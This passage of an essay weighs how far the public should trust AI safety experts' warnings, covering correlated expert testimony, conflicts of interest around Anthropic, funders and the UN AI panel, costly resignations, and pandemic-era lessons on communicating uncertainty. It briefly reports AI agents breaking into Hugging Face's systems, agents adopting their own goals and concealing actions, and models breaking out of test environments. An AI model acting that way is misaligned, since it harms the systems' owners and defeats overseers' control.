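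Field also asked how well people knew the ideas behind the warnings. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In his detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which doesn't agree with his abstract's figure of 21% who had heard of it. The least worried people knew the least about such ideas.

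Field concludes that better communication of the basic concepts would help. This assumes that learning the arguments makes people worried, which may well be true. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about instrumental convergence, which would produce the same correlation. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning, and a sceptic could cite that as the reason for the safety researchers' opinions.

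Selection also works in the opposite direction. A student who thinks that advanced AI will probably be a disaster has a good reason not to spend her career building it, so AI research as a whole should attract people who expect it to go well. About half of AI researchers still put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more. That result is more informative than the same result from AI safety experts would be, even though AI researchers as a whole have studied the question less.

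### Why ten warnings are not ten times one

Agreement among ten colleagues should not make anyone certain of human extinction, even though each new name after the September statements naturally seemed to strengthen the case. If the warnings were independent, ten would be enough. Two independent warnings with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would multiply the odds by 16, taking a listener from 10% to 64%. Ten would multiply the odds by more than a million and leave her practically certain.

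Multiplying is correct only if, given the truth about the danger, each expert's chance of warning doesn't depend on whether the others have warned. People who had the same teachers and read the same essays don't meet that condition. If one of them has made a mistake in reasoning, the others have probably made it too. Suppose that once the first expert has warned, the second will warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it isn't. His warning then multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, which raises the listener's probability that the danger is real from 31% to 36%, instead of to 64%. If he always repeats what the first expert says, her probability stays at 31%, as with Goldman's followers who believe whatever their guru believes.

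The people in Zeteo's list had mostly worked at the same three companies, and several were replying to the same thread on the same day. Together, their statements are stronger evidence than one person's, but much weaker than statements from nine independent people.

Some AI safety experts agree because they have seen the same things, which is different from having had the same teachers. Staff at frontier AI companies work with models that the public hasn't used, and what they see may be excellent evidence. If so, the first person's report should change a listener's view a lot, while later reports of the same observations mainly confirm that the first person didn't make it up.

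Epidemiologists in 2020 had also trained together and shared their models, so their opinions in February weren't independent of one another either. Their later agreement was convincing because different teams had measured different things. An error in the data from the Diamond Princess's passengers, for example, could not have caused an error in Spain's household antibody survey. AI safety research has some independent evidence of this kind, since separate groups now test models and investigate incidents, and their findings can disagree. But those findings concern how today's systems behave, and inferring a risk of extinction from them still requires arguments that nearly everyone in the field learned from the same small group of writers.

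### Researchers who changed their minds

The best reply to the charge of selection is that some of the people warning about AI weren't selected for being worried about it. Hinton and Bengio spent decades making neural networks work, and neither built his reputation by warning about them. Both began warning in 2023, late in their careers, after the systems had become much more capable. Someone who has spent his career on a technology is unlikely to say it might destroy humanity unless something has persuaded him, so the probability of a false warning is lower and the ratio in the example is higher. Their training doesn't dictate this conclusion, because LeCun had much the same training, was looking at much the same systems, and came to the opposite one.

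Two eminent converts don't settle the matter. Among thousands of senior researchers, a few will change their minds about almost anything, and those who become alarmed get more television coverage than those who stay calm. Karger made the same objection to Aaronson. The surveys help because they also include the researchers who stayed calm.

Amodei is a harder case. Alexander has found a record of him debating the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, years before he had a company. As Alexander argues, this shows that Amodei isn't inventing the danger for business reasons. But it also makes the selection problem worse, because Amodei may have already made up his mind by 2013 and would very likely have been worried in 2026 whatever happened in between.

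Amodei's warning keeps some of its value because he had refused to give it before. He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could have learned nothing about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. For three years he believed that AI was dangerous *and* that nobody should slow it down. In 2013 an outsider could already have guessed most of what his essay says about whether AI is dangerous, but he has since changed his mind about whether to slow down, and he gives his reasons. One of them, the attack by OpenAI's agents, is a public event that she can read about for herself.

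## Ties to the industry that creates the risk

Amodei runs one of the companies he wants to slow down, and he gets richer as it sells more AI. A listener can find this troubling without thinking he is lying, because financial interests can bias honest people too. The COVID-19 virus was not a commercial product, and people who suspected public health experts of serving an industry mostly had in mind the companies that sold the vaccines.

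### Selling the remedy and making the hazard

The suspicion of drug-company influence had some basis. Scott Gottlieb, who raised the alarm about the virus early, had joined Pfizer's board in June 2019, nearly three months after he left the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Pfizer sold roughly $37 billion of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. Stephen Hahn, who ran the FDA when it authorised the first vaccines, left in January 2021 and by the summer had joined the investment firm that founded Moderna. Moderna paid $400 million to the institute that Fauci led until the end of 2022, for a technique that government scientists had helped to invent. The FDA gets nearly half its budget from fees that companies pay.

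Someone who profits from a vaccine gains if people fear the disease and trust the vaccine, so these ties were a reason to check claims about both carefully. They mattered less for claims about the disease, because outsiders soon had outcome data that drug companies could not alter, such as the number of passengers who died on the Diamond Princess. Pfizer also had no COVID-19 vaccine when Gottlieb began warning about the disease.

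Many Americans doubt that their health agencies are independent. KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which fewer than half of adults had at least some confidence that the CDC, the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency would act without interference from outside interests. "Outside interests" could mean drug companies or politicians, and by then many people probably had politicians in mind. KFF also found that most parents trust their child's paediatrician for information about vaccines, while far fewer trust pharmaceutical companies. Yet paediatricians mostly recommend what those companies sell, so plenty of parents must be accepting advice to use a product whose maker they distrust.

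Companies that create a hazard usually want to play it down. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. If AI companies follow the same pattern, their employees should be saying that AI is safe, and a warning from one of them should count for more than a warning from an outsider. Some employees do take a calmer view. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, told reporters in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Her job may not explain her opinion, since the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel and works for no AI company, also complained about talk of killer robots.

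AI companies don't quite fit the tobacco precedent, because they also claim to sell a remedy for the risk they create. Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful people should be the ones to build it. A warning about AI can hurt such a company by frightening its customers, or help it by making its carefulness seem worth paying for. So an outsider who learns that a speaker works for Anthropic knows that the speaker has an interest, but can't easily tell whether it would lead the speaker to overstate or understate the risk.

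### Salaries, grants and access

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a record value of $1.5 trillion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees will become millionaires when they sell their shares, but many can't sell or give away most of them until spring. An Anthropic safety researcher who talks about AI risk this winter may therefore have most of their savings in a company that their words could damage. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. They would still have about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average, so the pledge reduces their financial motive to protect the company but doesn't remove it.

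Employees do not simply adopt the opinions that suit their employers. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that political donations by OpenAI's staff sided with Anthropic's position on regulation and against that of OpenAI's own leadership. And in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed the idea of pacing development, two months before Amodei did, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

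AI safety experts outside the companies often depend on grants. For years the largest charitable funder of their work was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Between 2019 and 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre that had almost no other funding. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that donors worried about AI have paid for journalism about it. It also cites a Politico report that a group "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy had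 funded fellows working on AI in the offices of Democratic senators.

Money from the companies' shares will be much larger than these grants. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. That is more than 700 times what the Georgetown centre received. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Much of the money will go to causes such as global health and animal welfare. But if even a small part goes to AI safety, a large share of the field's income will come from shares in the companies its experts warn about.

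AI safety experts depend on AI companies for access to the models, and this is the tie with no real counterpart in the pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and laboratories in other countries could then work on it without permission from anyone who profited from it. The most capable AI models belong to companies, which decide who may examine them and how closely. Evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to be tactful. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel had warned about developers assessing their own systems, then relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The panel may have had little choice, because often only the developers have the evidence.

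### What a company could gain by frightening people

Some people think the companies want the public to be afraid. Alexander collected their theories in October and called them all "clearly false". One theory is that the warnings are a way to boast about the technology, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of doing a company's office work.

Alexander thinks the most popular theory is that the companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that concentrate AI in fewer hands and make it less transparent. Reason is a libertarian magazine, but supporters of regulation worry about this too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design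 the rules.

Others suspect that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm companies are doing now. Last summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the UN panel devoted its first special brief to the breach. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated corporate carelessness as a puzzle about how AI behaves. They argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving the agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and leaving the rules weak. They think courts can deal with that through ordinary liability law, without settling whether AI might one day escape control.

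### Alexander's replies

Alexander answers that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as those inside. His main evidence is the worry that AI researchers, most of them academics, expressed in the 2024 survey. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but weaker evidence that the academics are free of industry influence, since some of them have industry grants or would like industry jobs. Alexander also lists Hinton among the unaffiliated, although Hinton used to work at Google. This mistake does little harm to his argument, because Hinton left Google to speak about the danger.

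He also replies that the companies' leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. In 2017 Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped organisations developing AI could be made to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI labs might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money. Amodei's call in 2026 for companies to agree on a pace is close to what he wanted in 2017, before he had any Anthropic shares to promote.

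Even if Amodei didn't make up his fears to help the listing, a subtler worry remains. Of the many people who were afraid of AI in 2013, those who now run AI companies came to believe that the right response was to build it themselves. They may believe this sincerely, but they also became billionaires by acting on it.

Alexander's remaining reply is that such plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb". This answers the advertising theory better for some warnings than for others. A company is boasting when it announces that its model has found a security flaw no human could find. But when Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, he is telling customers that the company may lose control of what it sells, which no marketing department would want. Pollard mentions warnings about risk among the causes of the sector's volatility. Still, investors valued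 Anthropic at a record $1.5 trillion two months after its chief executive had called for a slowdown, so the warnings can't have hurt its business much.

The companies are not behaving as if they had a common plan to shut out rivals. Brockman is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side. Such a plan would make sense, since large companies can spread the cost of safety testing over more customers, and an agreement among the leaders to limit the speed of development would look like a cartel whatever its purpose. But inviting government involvement is also dangerous for a company. In June 2026, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues recount, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and the government took 18 days to reverse the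 order.

Even if a company hopes to profit from a rule, that is little evidence about whether the danger is real. Locksmiths, for example, profit from fear of burglary, but burglaries do happen. The profit motive is still a good reason to check whether the rule would reduce the danger or only limit competition.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi provide better evidence on distraction than Alexander does. In 2025 they published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were already much more concerned about immediate harms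 than about catastrophe.

The experiments showed people only a few headlines, much less than the coverage in September 2026. A larger limitation is that they measured ordinary readers' worries, not how officials and expert panels use their time. That time is limited, so a panel that writes about loss of control this month can't spend those hours on another subject. Tucker and colleagues' complaint is closer to this trade-off, which no survey of newspaper readers can measure.

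Their complaint about the brief seems only half right. The panel's announcement, the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, as the critics do. It adds that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Both could be true. A court can make a carmaker pay for a crash, but engineers still have to find out why the brakes failed if the next model is to have better ones. Liability also makes companies pay only after the damage is done, which is little help if the damage is too large for any company to pay for.

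### What a costly warning is worth

People are less suspicious of a speaker's motives when the warning harms the speaker's own interests. American courts usually exclude second-hand testimony, but they make an exception for some "statements against interest", which are so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them true.

The likelihood ratio measures how much such a warning could change a listener's belief. Suppose a listener gives some danger a 10% chance of being real and is watching one particular safety researcher at an AI company. With invented numbers, the chance that he resigns, gives up a fortune in shares and warns the public is 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it isn't. Both chances are low because few people would do this in any circumstances, but their ratio is 10. If he does it, her odds therefore go from 1:9 to 10:9, and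 her belief rises from 10% to 10/19, or about 53%. A warning can be very informative even though most people who see the danger would never give it.

The result holds only if she picked the researcher beforehand. If the company has 1,000 people like him, about ten would resign in this way even if there were no danger, and about 100 if there were. She would expect to hear of at least one resignation in either case, so hearing of one should hardly change her estimate of the danger. She needs to know the proportion who resign. Alexander says that dozens of people have left AI companies to warn about them or campaign against them, but nobody has published how many worried employees could have left and didn't.

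Resigning is most clearly against a person's interest when he gives up money he could have kept. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he thought refusing could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the threat, but he couldn't have known it would. Coxon probably gave up millions. An employee who has already sold his shares gives up much less by leaving, and one who moves to a competitor may gain from criticising his old firm. Someone who leaves to start a nonprofit that warns about AI needs donors to take the warning seriously. Resigning can also bring fame, which some people value highly. Johnston reports that the posts announcing Coxon's resignation had 173 million views within about two and a half weeks.

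Staying in the job is harder to interpret. Under an idea known as SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), people who think their AI company is recklessly endangering the world should quit and tell the media and governments why. Alexander opposes it because he wants to leave room for a plan in which the more careful companies get ahead of the others and use their lead to make their systems safer. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate, because in both the good guys essentially build dangerous AI first.

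Whether or not Alexander's argument is right, an employee may believe it, so outsiders can't infer from his staying that he is calm. He may be terrified and think he does more good inside. But staying also lets him keep his salary and shares, so his reasons for it are less credible than they would be if acting on them cost him money.

A large sacrifice shows that the speaker believes what he says, and the courts' exception likewise concerns what a reasonable speaker would have believed. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the worried insiders are sincere and not merely marketing, but says their sincerity gives no one else a reason to agree with them. He thinks nearly all of them belong to one community with its own peculiar ideas. In the example, the 0.01 has to include people who would sacrifice a fortune for a mistaken belief. If such people are common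 enough to raise that figure to 0.05, the ratio drops to 2 and the listener's probability ends up at 18% instead of 53%.

### Donors' shares and the choice of questions

Alexander's replies address claims of a plot, but conflicts of interest can distort a field even when nobody is plotting. Moskovitz, his foundation's main donor, has invested in Anthropic. If Anthropic benefits from rules that favour careful companies, he gains from research that supports those rules, but he may lose if the rules slow everyone down. His investment doesn't show that the foundation made any grant for the wrong reason, but readers of research it funded would want to know about the investment and how it might bias the work.

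The problem will grow once Anthropic's employees can give their shares away. A small nonprofit that evaluates AI models could find that its largest donors made their money at Anthropic, one of the companies it evaluates. If its director published a damning result about Anthropic, he would annoy those donors and, if investors reacted, reduce the value of the shares they had left to give. He might publish anyway, but he could also avoid the conflict by never running the test.

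A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Even in a study that looks sound, a sponsor can get the result it likes by choosing the question, for instance by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative.

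Something similar could happen in AI safety even if no paper were false. A company has good reason to pay for research on making a powerful model obedient, but much less reason to pay for research on whether to build it. Outsiders reading the results would learn a lot about how to make the model obedient and might conclude that the question of whether to build it had an obvious answer. Tucker and colleagues have the same concern about the UN panel's preliminary report. The report emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk, gives less attention to harm from existing systems and doesn't explain how the panel ranked its topics. They don't doubt the members' integrity, but they note that the emphasis matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members.

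### The UN panel and its donors

Four days after the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. This was not an admission that the conflicts had changed any finding, but the episode was embarrassing because the panel's name describes it as independent.

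The panel's members must disclose their conflicts of interest and serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. But as of July, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, the panel had published no declarations of individual members' interests. It named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a fund of the Omidyar Network, but did not give amounts or conditions. The critics said this was "not evidence of capture".

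Public health has better systems for disclosing experts' ties to industry. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, where anyone can check a vaccine adviser's ties to drug companies, and the WHO discloses advisers' interests before meetings and in reports. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains part of the difference. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so its founding resolution didn't say how it would get its rules of procedure. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, member states decide the conflict-of-interest policy.

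The AI panel's members have known ties to different interests. Barral's employer sells AI. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines the overlapping roles of Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, which involve government money. In 2025 Britain announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for the institute he founded, citing his position as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. He also leads a project funded by a British programme whose advisory board he joined. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that when the panel was appointed, Ukraine complained that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Publishing the declarations would let readers check whether the members with a stake in a question wrote about it, though it wouldn't remove any of these ties.

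Well-informed critics with no ties at all are hard to find. Tucker and colleagues disclose at the end of their July article that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. The website that published the article also discloses that it has taken money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take these ties into account because they were disclosed.

### Money behind the attacks on AI safety

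Critics who tell the public to follow the money seldom mention who funds their own side. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting attacks on people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One held that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Another called effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". The arguments were old, but use of all nine spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

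Many of the most active accounts had links to the AI industry or the White House. They included the accounts of Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and funds some of the political groups involved. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX".

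Johnston's analysis is better evidence of who took part in the backlash than of whether anyone organised it. He searched for accounts spreading a particular message, so he was certain to find some, and such a famous resignation would have provoked a burst of criticism even if nobody had organised one. Several of the busiest critics had no known tie to the industry, including Mike Adams, a supplement seller who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, who writes from the left and dismisses fears about AI as industry hype. Johnston also concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to draw public attention to AI risk, and writes that the accusation fits the accusers "just as much as it fits their targets".

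Ignoring everyone with a financial stake in AI would exclude most of the people who have worked with the newest models, along with many of their loudest critics. The critics' stake is easier to interpret. Investors in AI companies generally lose money if strict rules slow those companies down, as cigarette makers did, so their reassurances deserve the same skepticism as any seller's claims. It is much less clear how much Anthropic's stake should reduce trust in its warnings.

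### Afraid of AI and suspicious of its makers

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. At least 47% were both concerned and distrustful, since only 27% were outside the concerned group.

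The campaign group Fight for the Future had already recommended this combination. Its statement, *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), asks Congress for strict regulation that industry leaders don't write and that doesn't entrench the largest companies.

The poll doesn't prove that people heard the companies' warnings and believed them despite distrusting the companies. They may have picked up the fear from Hinton or from films. Distrust may even cause some of the fear, since a powerful technology is more frightening in the hands of people one doesn't trust. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%), which fits that explanation. The result also fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding, because respondents still feared human misuse after three weeks of headlines about rogue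 AI.

In April 2023, 46% of Americans were already very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, according to a YouGov poll. Worry has probably grown since then, but more people would have agreed with Quinnipiac's milder phrase, "threaten human survival", in any year.

People also want AI companies to go more slowly. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which 64% chose "too fast". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. This is close to Amodei's own proposal, but most respondents had little or no trust in people like him, and under independent standards they would not have to rely on what he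 says.

Americans view AI scientists more favorably than AI executives, but still without much warmth. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. This more negative view came mostly from doubts about AI scientists' prudence, particularly a belief that AI research was having unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were less divided by party than views of the other two groups. The survey asked about AI scientists as a whole, most of whom build AI rather than warn about it, so AI safety experts share the public's main complaint about them.

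## Lessons about trust that carry over

Some lessons about trust from the pandemic apply to AI safety experts, despite the differences between the two groups. People who learn that an expert misled them have a reason to doubt what that expert says next, whether the subject is viruses or AI. This is true even if the expert has no official power and owns no shares in any company. The evidence is uneven, since most of it comes from experiments on vaccine messages and some from the recollections of people who advised health agencies.

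### Don't shade facts to steer people

In February 2020 the WHO said that masks were unlikely to prevent infection and that only sick people should wear them. Hospitals were running short of medical masks, and officials feared that the public would buy up the rest. On 29 February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" for the general public. In the same message he warned that everyone would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. People could easily see that masks that protected health workers might also protect them. In April the CDC began recommending cloth masks in places such as grocery stores.

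Experts were unsure about cloth masks in February, and some of the change in April reflected new evidence. But officials also lost trust because they combined a good reason for asking people not to buy medical masks with the inaccurate claim that masks would not protect ordinary people. *Science communication and public trust in science* suggests they could have said instead that nobody was sure how well cloth masks worked, but that they were probably better than nothing. That message would also have prepared people for later advice to switch to better masks. It might not have stopped the panic buying, but governments could restrict sales of medical masks, as some did.

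Sandman has spent about 50 years advising companies, governments and activists on how to talk about risk. In *What Goes Into an Expert’s Expert Judgment Other Than That Expert’s Expertise* (2024), he notes that Fauci has acknowledged discouraging masks partly because of the shortage. Fauci did something similar with herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune that the virus stops spreading. In December 2020 he told the *New York Times* that he had said this would take 70% to 75% of the population when polls showed that only about half of Americans would accept a vaccine. When more people became willing, he raised the figure to 80% or 85%.

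When some experts shade their statements, it also becomes harder to believe the ones who are telling the truth. Suppose half the senior researchers at an AI company think the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and the other half think it is 2%, but they all tell reporters 2%. A listener who knows about this habit can only take the average, 11%, so a researcher who really believes 2% can't get anyone to believe him. Outsiders would learn a lot from hearing a worried expert become less worried, but only if worried experts don't routinely sound calmer than they are.

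Coxon wrote that this happens in AI, where he said senior researchers soften their fears in the press to sound sensible. The mask advice was meant to protect the supply of masks, whereas a researcher who softens his fears to sound sensible is protecting his own standing, but both mislead the public. So far the claim rests mainly on Coxon's word. Hubinger's reply, which Stanciuc reported, is some evidence against it, because a senior researcher who says publicly that his company has no plan yet isn't softening much. But a colleague had just made it easier to be blunt, so the reply is weak evidence of what people like him normally say.

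AI safety experts are probably just as tempted to exaggerate. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, observes that some of the most extreme views of AI risk were the ones that reached the wider public, which he attributes mainly to the fact that "fear sells". An expert who has watched careful warnings go unnoticed for years could easily conclude that giving a higher estimate of the risk would do more good.

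People who shade facts can reply that doing so works. Sandman's public health clients told him that their half-truths had saved lives, and they could document this. Before COVID-19, he had little evidence that the half-truths were reducing public trust in his clients. Similarly, an AI researcher who tells a minister the risk is "30%" may never get a second meeting, but might get a law passed by calling it "a serious risk" instead.

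Leaving out a number or choosing a calm phrase is honest as long as the listener doesn't come away believing something the speaker thinks is false. Misleading people is harder to defend for AI than it was for masks. The mask advice had to work for a few weeks, until factories could make more masks, while a warning about AI may have to be believed for many years. An epidemiologist who loses people's trust can also win some of it back by predicting deaths accurately. AI safety experts have no comparable way to regain trust on the question of catastrophe, so they have more to lose if they are caught misleading people.

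### State uncertainty, and what would change the advice

In spring 2020 the White House often cited a model from the University of Washington. Its makers first forecast 90,000 American deaths, then lowered this to 60,000 in April. *Covid-19*, Dyer's article in the medical journal *BMJ*, reported that in May they raised it to 134,475 by 4 August. They raised it because states were lifting lockdowns and people had begun to move around more even before that. But anyone who had heard only the three numbers could reasonably have thought the modellers were guessing. The May forecast also had a 95% range, from 95,092 to 242,890. By 4 August the United States had reported over 150,000 deaths, well above the best guess but inside the range.

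Experts often leave out the range of their estimates because they expect it to weaken the message, and some evidence supports them. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020 to test how the presentation of COVID-19 models affected trust. Messages that emphasized the most alarming projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science, according to Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). Giving a range instead of a single number lowered support, according to HealthExec's *Acknowledgement of uncertainty a must in COVID communication*.

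The advantage of sounding certain may not last. When Kreps and Kriner told people that projections had changed, this tended to shrink the gains from downplaying uncertainty and sometimes reduced trust in science. Kreps advised scientists to present models as "simplifications of reality and our best estimate" (quoted in PsyPost's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust*, 2020).

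In the same experiments, a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, criticizing the models cut support for using them to guide reopening by 13%. Criticism from Republicans had no such effect, apparently because people expected it.

Researchers have to follow the same people through both stages to find out whether admitting uncertainty early protects an expert later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) did this with 328 British adults in November 2020, in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. Everyone imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective, that there was a "very good chance" it would work for them, and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The other group heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more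 precise figure, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then learned that the best new research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%.

Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced either. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had heard the confident version. For both measures, the average losses in the two groups differed by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). This effect is modest, but it came from changing only a few sentences. If the losses follow a bell curve, a random person from the confident group had about a 60% chance of losing more trust than a random person from the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

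However, the confident speaker had also promised an end to restrictions, so people may have been punishing him for breaking that promise. And 40% is below the 50% to 70% range too, so both ranges were wrong, but listeners were more forgiving of the speaker who had admitted he might be wrong.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns ran a cleaner test with 2,165 British adults in December 2020, reported in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. Everyone saw the same best estimate of a vaccine's safety or effectiveness, and some also saw a confidence interval. They were then shown later results that were worse than the estimate but just inside the interval. Adding the interval did not significantly reduce belief in the estimate or willingness to be vaccinated, and it partly protected confidence in the vaccine after the worse results. The study measured what people thought of the vaccine,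 not of the speaker, so only the smaller and messier experiment is direct evidence about trust in the speaker.

Stedtnitz and colleagues think the range works by changing what people expect. News that falls inside the expected range shocks people less and so changes fewer minds. Nothing about this is specific to vaccines, and predictions about AI will certainly need revising. An expert who says that AI will be able to do some job by 2028 will look foolish in 2029 if it can't, but she won't if she said "probably between 2027 and 2033".

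Forecasters can easily abuse that protection by giving ranges so wide that almost no outcome could prove them wrong, such as saying that disaster could come at any time between next year and 2100. The COVID-19 forecasting hub dealt with this by penalizing needlessly wide ranges, but nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe that way. AI safety experts can instead say in advance which observations would change their advice. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 and called for slower development in 2026. His reasons are plausible, but critics can suspect that he found them after deciding. They would have much less reason to suspect this if he had said in 2023 that he would change his mind once AI was speeding up its own development and AI agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack.

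The lesson should also apply to good news. An expert who says that AI will probably escape human control could name tests that would halve her estimate of the risk if the next generation of models passed them. This would give listeners some evidence that her warnings depend on what happens.

A more serious difficulty is that AI safety experts disagree with each other, and this kind of uncertainty tends to lower credibility. *Key topics in pandemic health risk communication* (Berg, Shortt and colleagues, 2022) cites a review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice of experiments on how uncertainty affects credibility. Telling people about technical uncertainty, such as a probability, either raised credibility or made no difference, while telling them that scientists disagree most often lowered it. Stedtnitz and colleagues add that numerical ranges do less harm than vague words, perhaps because a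 range suggests that the speaker has the uncertainty under control.

A vaccine trial produces a confidence interval from data, but nobody can calculate one for an AI catastrophe. The gap between AI researchers' estimates and those from the summit on existential risk comes mostly from disagreement. Experts who are candid about that disagreement should therefore expect to lose some credibility at first. The British participants' experience with vaccines doesn't contradict this.

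Hiding the disagreement would be worse, because LeCun and others will keep disagreeing on television. But experts can make clear that some questions are more disputed than others. Researchers can measure how often a model breaks out of a test environment and give the uncertainty as a range. Whether such breakouts will lead to a catastrophe is a matter of judgment, and informed people disagree about it. If experts discuss both in the same tone, listeners may wrongly conclude that researchers can't agree on anything.

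### Disclose unwelcome facts

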